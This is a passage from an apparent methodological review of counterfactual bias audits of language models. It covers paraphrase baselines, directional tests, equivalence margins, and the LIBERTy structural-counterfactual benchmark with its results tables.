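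Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, reports a similar pattern in real data. The study gave ten open models 362 English test items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and measured which one the model found more likely. Rewording an item in English changed its score almost as much as translating it into another language, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.21. But the average score fell in all 70 combinations of model and language, and 28 of the falls were statistically reliable. None of the 30 comparisons with reworded English showed a reliable shift. (Kumar adds that a lower average does not show that a model is less biased in the other language.)

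For DiscrimEval, Yang and colleagues did not report whether the paraphrases also shifted the log-odds in one direction on average. If the paraphrases raised the log-odds as often as they lowered them, rewording would not account for an average rise of 1.00. That rise could also come from a few scenarios with very large shifts. They write that their regression does not apply as directly to these comparisons, which all start from one reference profile. But they had the log-odds for both the edited text and the paraphrase in every scenario, so they could have tested the average difference between the two.

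*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) examines models that judge whether texts are biased. It counts how often noise in the text changes a verdict from neutral to biased and how often it does the reverse, then tests whether the two counts differ. *Instability Floors* (2026), on clinical AI agents, recommends reporting flip rates beside a baseline and using McNemar's test to check whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other.

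### Paraphrases that add or change facts

A paraphrase baseline assumes that the paraphrase doesn't change the facts. In one patient description, a 28-year-old woman reports a "somewhat intense" ache in her arms when she sneezes. One paraphrase changes a single word, making the ache "fairly intense", which a doctor might read as slightly worse. A longer paraphrase adds that the pain is more of an ache than a sharp stab, which the patient had not mentioned. A model that changes its answer after reading the longer version may be responding to a new symptom.

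Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes make their baseline too large, so a real effect of gender must be larger to stand out. They propose the paraphrase only as one possible comparison, and other researchers have used edits closer to the one under test. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male" and separately replaces the name Keisha with Aaliyah, another Black woman's name. The second edit shows how much a new name matters when it suggests the same group.

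*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserts the word "standing" in the same position as "White" or "Black". On its selection task, the average F1 score of five models rose by 0.102 with "Black" and by 0.025 with "White", but fell by 0.008 with "standing". The rises therefore did not come simply from adding a word. One neutral word is a narrow control, however, and another might have had a larger effect.

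The size of the baseline also depends on how the tester produces it. Kumar reworded the English items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. Translating through German often reproduced the original sentence and gave the smallest baseline, while Japanese gave the largest. A tester could make the same bias seem significant or insignificant by switching languages, so she should choose the baseline before seeing the results.

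Basu and Chakraborty compared the targeted edit in each case with 20 replacements of random words. They calculate a "win rate", the share of cases in which the targeted edit flips the decision more often than the random replacements do, and treat a rate above 55% as evidence of a real effect. Under their published formula, the targeted edit can win only in cases where it flips the decision, so the win rate cannot be higher than the flip rate. Their average flip rates were below 6% for all three kinds of edit, far too low for the win rate to reach 55%.

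### Failing to beat the baseline

To check that their method could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, and every measure showed a significant effect. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant at the 5% level. The method can evidently detect a very large effect and seldom detects one where none is expected.

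Neither check shows how well it detects a small, consistent bias, such as a model slightly favouring one group throughout. Their simulations include smaller effects, which the Jensen–Shannon divergence detected much better than the flip rate did. But the simulated edits raised the score as often as they lowered it, so the simulations provide little evidence about detecting a bias in one direction.

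Kumar's check is more informative for that purpose. It raises the probability of the stereotyped continuation by a known amount in the reworded English items and counts how often the test detects the shift. With about 360 items, the test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in only 19%. An auditor who runs this check knows how large a bias her negative result can rule out.

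*Instability Floors* describes a difference that stays within the baseline as "uninformative, not evidence of no effect". To show that an effect is negligible, testers can set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would ignore. The whole confidence interval must lie within this margin. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses such margins and runs the same prompts repeatedly. With a margin of one percentage point, the MedQA result for the smaller model would not show that the effect is negligible, since its interval runs from about −2 to 3 points.

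Yang and colleagues also describe their negative results as failures to distinguish an effect from rewording. Their results are strong evidence against treating a raw flip rate as a measure of bias, but much weaker evidence that the models ignore gender or race.

### Which earlier results are exposed

The argument casts the most doubt on results obtained by counting changes regardless of direction, with no rewording for comparison. Matton and colleagues measured the effects of concepts in this way. In their bake-sale question, two edits had effects of only 0.03, which might be due to rewording alone. These edits provide a rough baseline, so GPT-4o's effect of 0.64 for wealth is harder to dismiss.

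A result from a single case may also depend on its wording, however many times the researchers ran it. GPT-3.5 chose the female nursing candidate too often for chance variation between runs to explain it. But all the trials used the same two texts, and rewording them without changing the facts might also have changed the choice. The same applies to the robbery verdict that changed with the victim's job. Averaging over many different cases would help, because accidental effects of wording should then partly cancel.

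Random sensitivity to wording is a less likely explanation for the hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because it would not make every gap favour the same groups. Arcuschin and colleagues' test for unmentioned factors also considers the direction of the effect, and the experiments with planted hints counted switches to one particular answer.

A directional test still needs a suitable baseline because it does not protect against a side effect that always shifts the result the same way. For example, some edits that added fluent Spanish also added translation work, which could consistently raise the approval rate. In the Q-Pain experiment, paraphrasing alone shifted GPT-2's average probability of denying treatment in all 28 comparisons.

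### Letting one change cause others

All these controls try to change one fact and keep the others fixed. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) let other facts change too if they depend on the first, because a real difference in education, for example, may lead to a difference in work experience. They generate texts from a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and a random noise term.

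In one of their three datasets, the model under test rates job applicants from a personal statement. An applicant's education E depends on numerical codes for race R, age group A and gender G:

E = 0.4(R + A + G) + ε, rounded and limited to values from 0 to 3.

For example, a 40-year-old Black woman has the codes R = 0, A = 1 and G = 0. With a noise term of 0.75, the formula gives 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing G to 1 for a man gives 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The higher degree can then affect work experience, certificates, volunteering and socioeconomic status through other equations. Toker and colleagues based these relationships loosely on labour statistics and do not present them as a description of the real world.

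They create a second version of a text in three steps:

1. Keep the noise terms of the original, along with its narrative outline and an invented personal background.
2. Change the chosen concept.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values at temperature zero.

The result is a structural counterfactual, which shows what the text would have been if only that concept had been different at the start. An ordinary edit changes the woman to a man and keeps the degree the same, so it measures the model's response to gender alone. The structural version also changes the degree, so it includes the effect of that change. A lender who wants to know whether her model penalises women who have the same record as men needs the ordinary edit.

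Another dataset contains interviews with nurses, which a model uses to predict whether they experience verbal or physical violence at work. The third contains medical forum posts, from which a model diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Together, the three datasets include 3,247 pairs of original and counterfactual texts.

### Scoring explanations against known changes

Toker and colleagues used these pairs to test methods that estimate how much a concept affects a model. They measured the distance between the estimated and actual effects, where 0 is perfect. They also introduced a second measure, order-faithfulness, which is the share of comparisons between two effects that an explanation ranks correctly. For example, if a change in education raises the probability of a good rating by 0.20 and volunteering raises it by 0.05, an explanation should give education the higher score. The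 scale of the scores doesn't matter, so 3 and 1 would be as good as 0.20 and 0.05.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | Finds similar texts with the other value, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Concept matching | Finds texts whose other concepts are similar | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| General text matching | Finds similar texts with a general similarity model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
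| Edits by a language model | Has Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the text with the other value | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | Removes the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Its order-faithfulness was 0.88 for DeBERTa, a small model trained on the task, but only 0.70 for GPT-4o. This may be partly because the matching method also uses a DeBERTa model trained on the same task.

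Edits by a language model had done best on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, where people had written the counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is because language models are good at imitating human editors, and human edits were the standard. On their own benchmark, the model also has to guess what else the equations would change. Their results may slightly understate how well this method works, because the editing prompt they chose scored 0.54 for order-faithfulness in a preliminary test, while another scored 0.58.

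Even with known equations, changing one fact can alter other parts of the text. In one published pair, only the applicant's socioeconomic status is meant to change, from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement, neither of which was in the original. Toker and colleagues regard the measured effects as exact on the grounds that temperature zero makes the generated text deterministic. In Atil and colleagues' experiments, however, GPT-4o often produced different texts at temperature zero. Human raters gave the pairs an average plausibility score of 4.4 out of 5, but the texts in the job data expressed only about 85% of the intended values.

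### Are models less sensitive to race and gender?

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of post-training, though GPT-4o was the only one they tested. They measure sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. The table shows results for the workplace violence data, and its last row gives each concept's effect according to the equations.

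| | Race | Gender | Age | Department | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Effect in the equations | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o was less sensitive to gender and age than the equations implied it should be, but more sensitive to race. It had never been exposed to data from these equations, so there was no particular reason for its answers to match them. In the job data, its sensitivity was low for both gender (0.21) and certificates (0.23).

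Llama's sensitivity to all seven concepts in the violence data, including department and seniority, was almost equally low. One would expect this if Llama mostly reacted to the rewriting of the text, whichever concept had changed, and it does not suggest a special reluctance to use demographic facts. Toker and colleagues could test this by having GPT-4o write a text twice from the same values and measuring how much the predictions differ.

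The instructions also make the demographic results hard to apply elsewhere. For the job data, GPT-4o had instructions to use both professional and demographic information. For the violence data, the prompt included a statement that gender, age and race were known to be linked to the risk. A model might treat the same facts quite differently if it had instructions to ignore them, or instructions that did not mention them.
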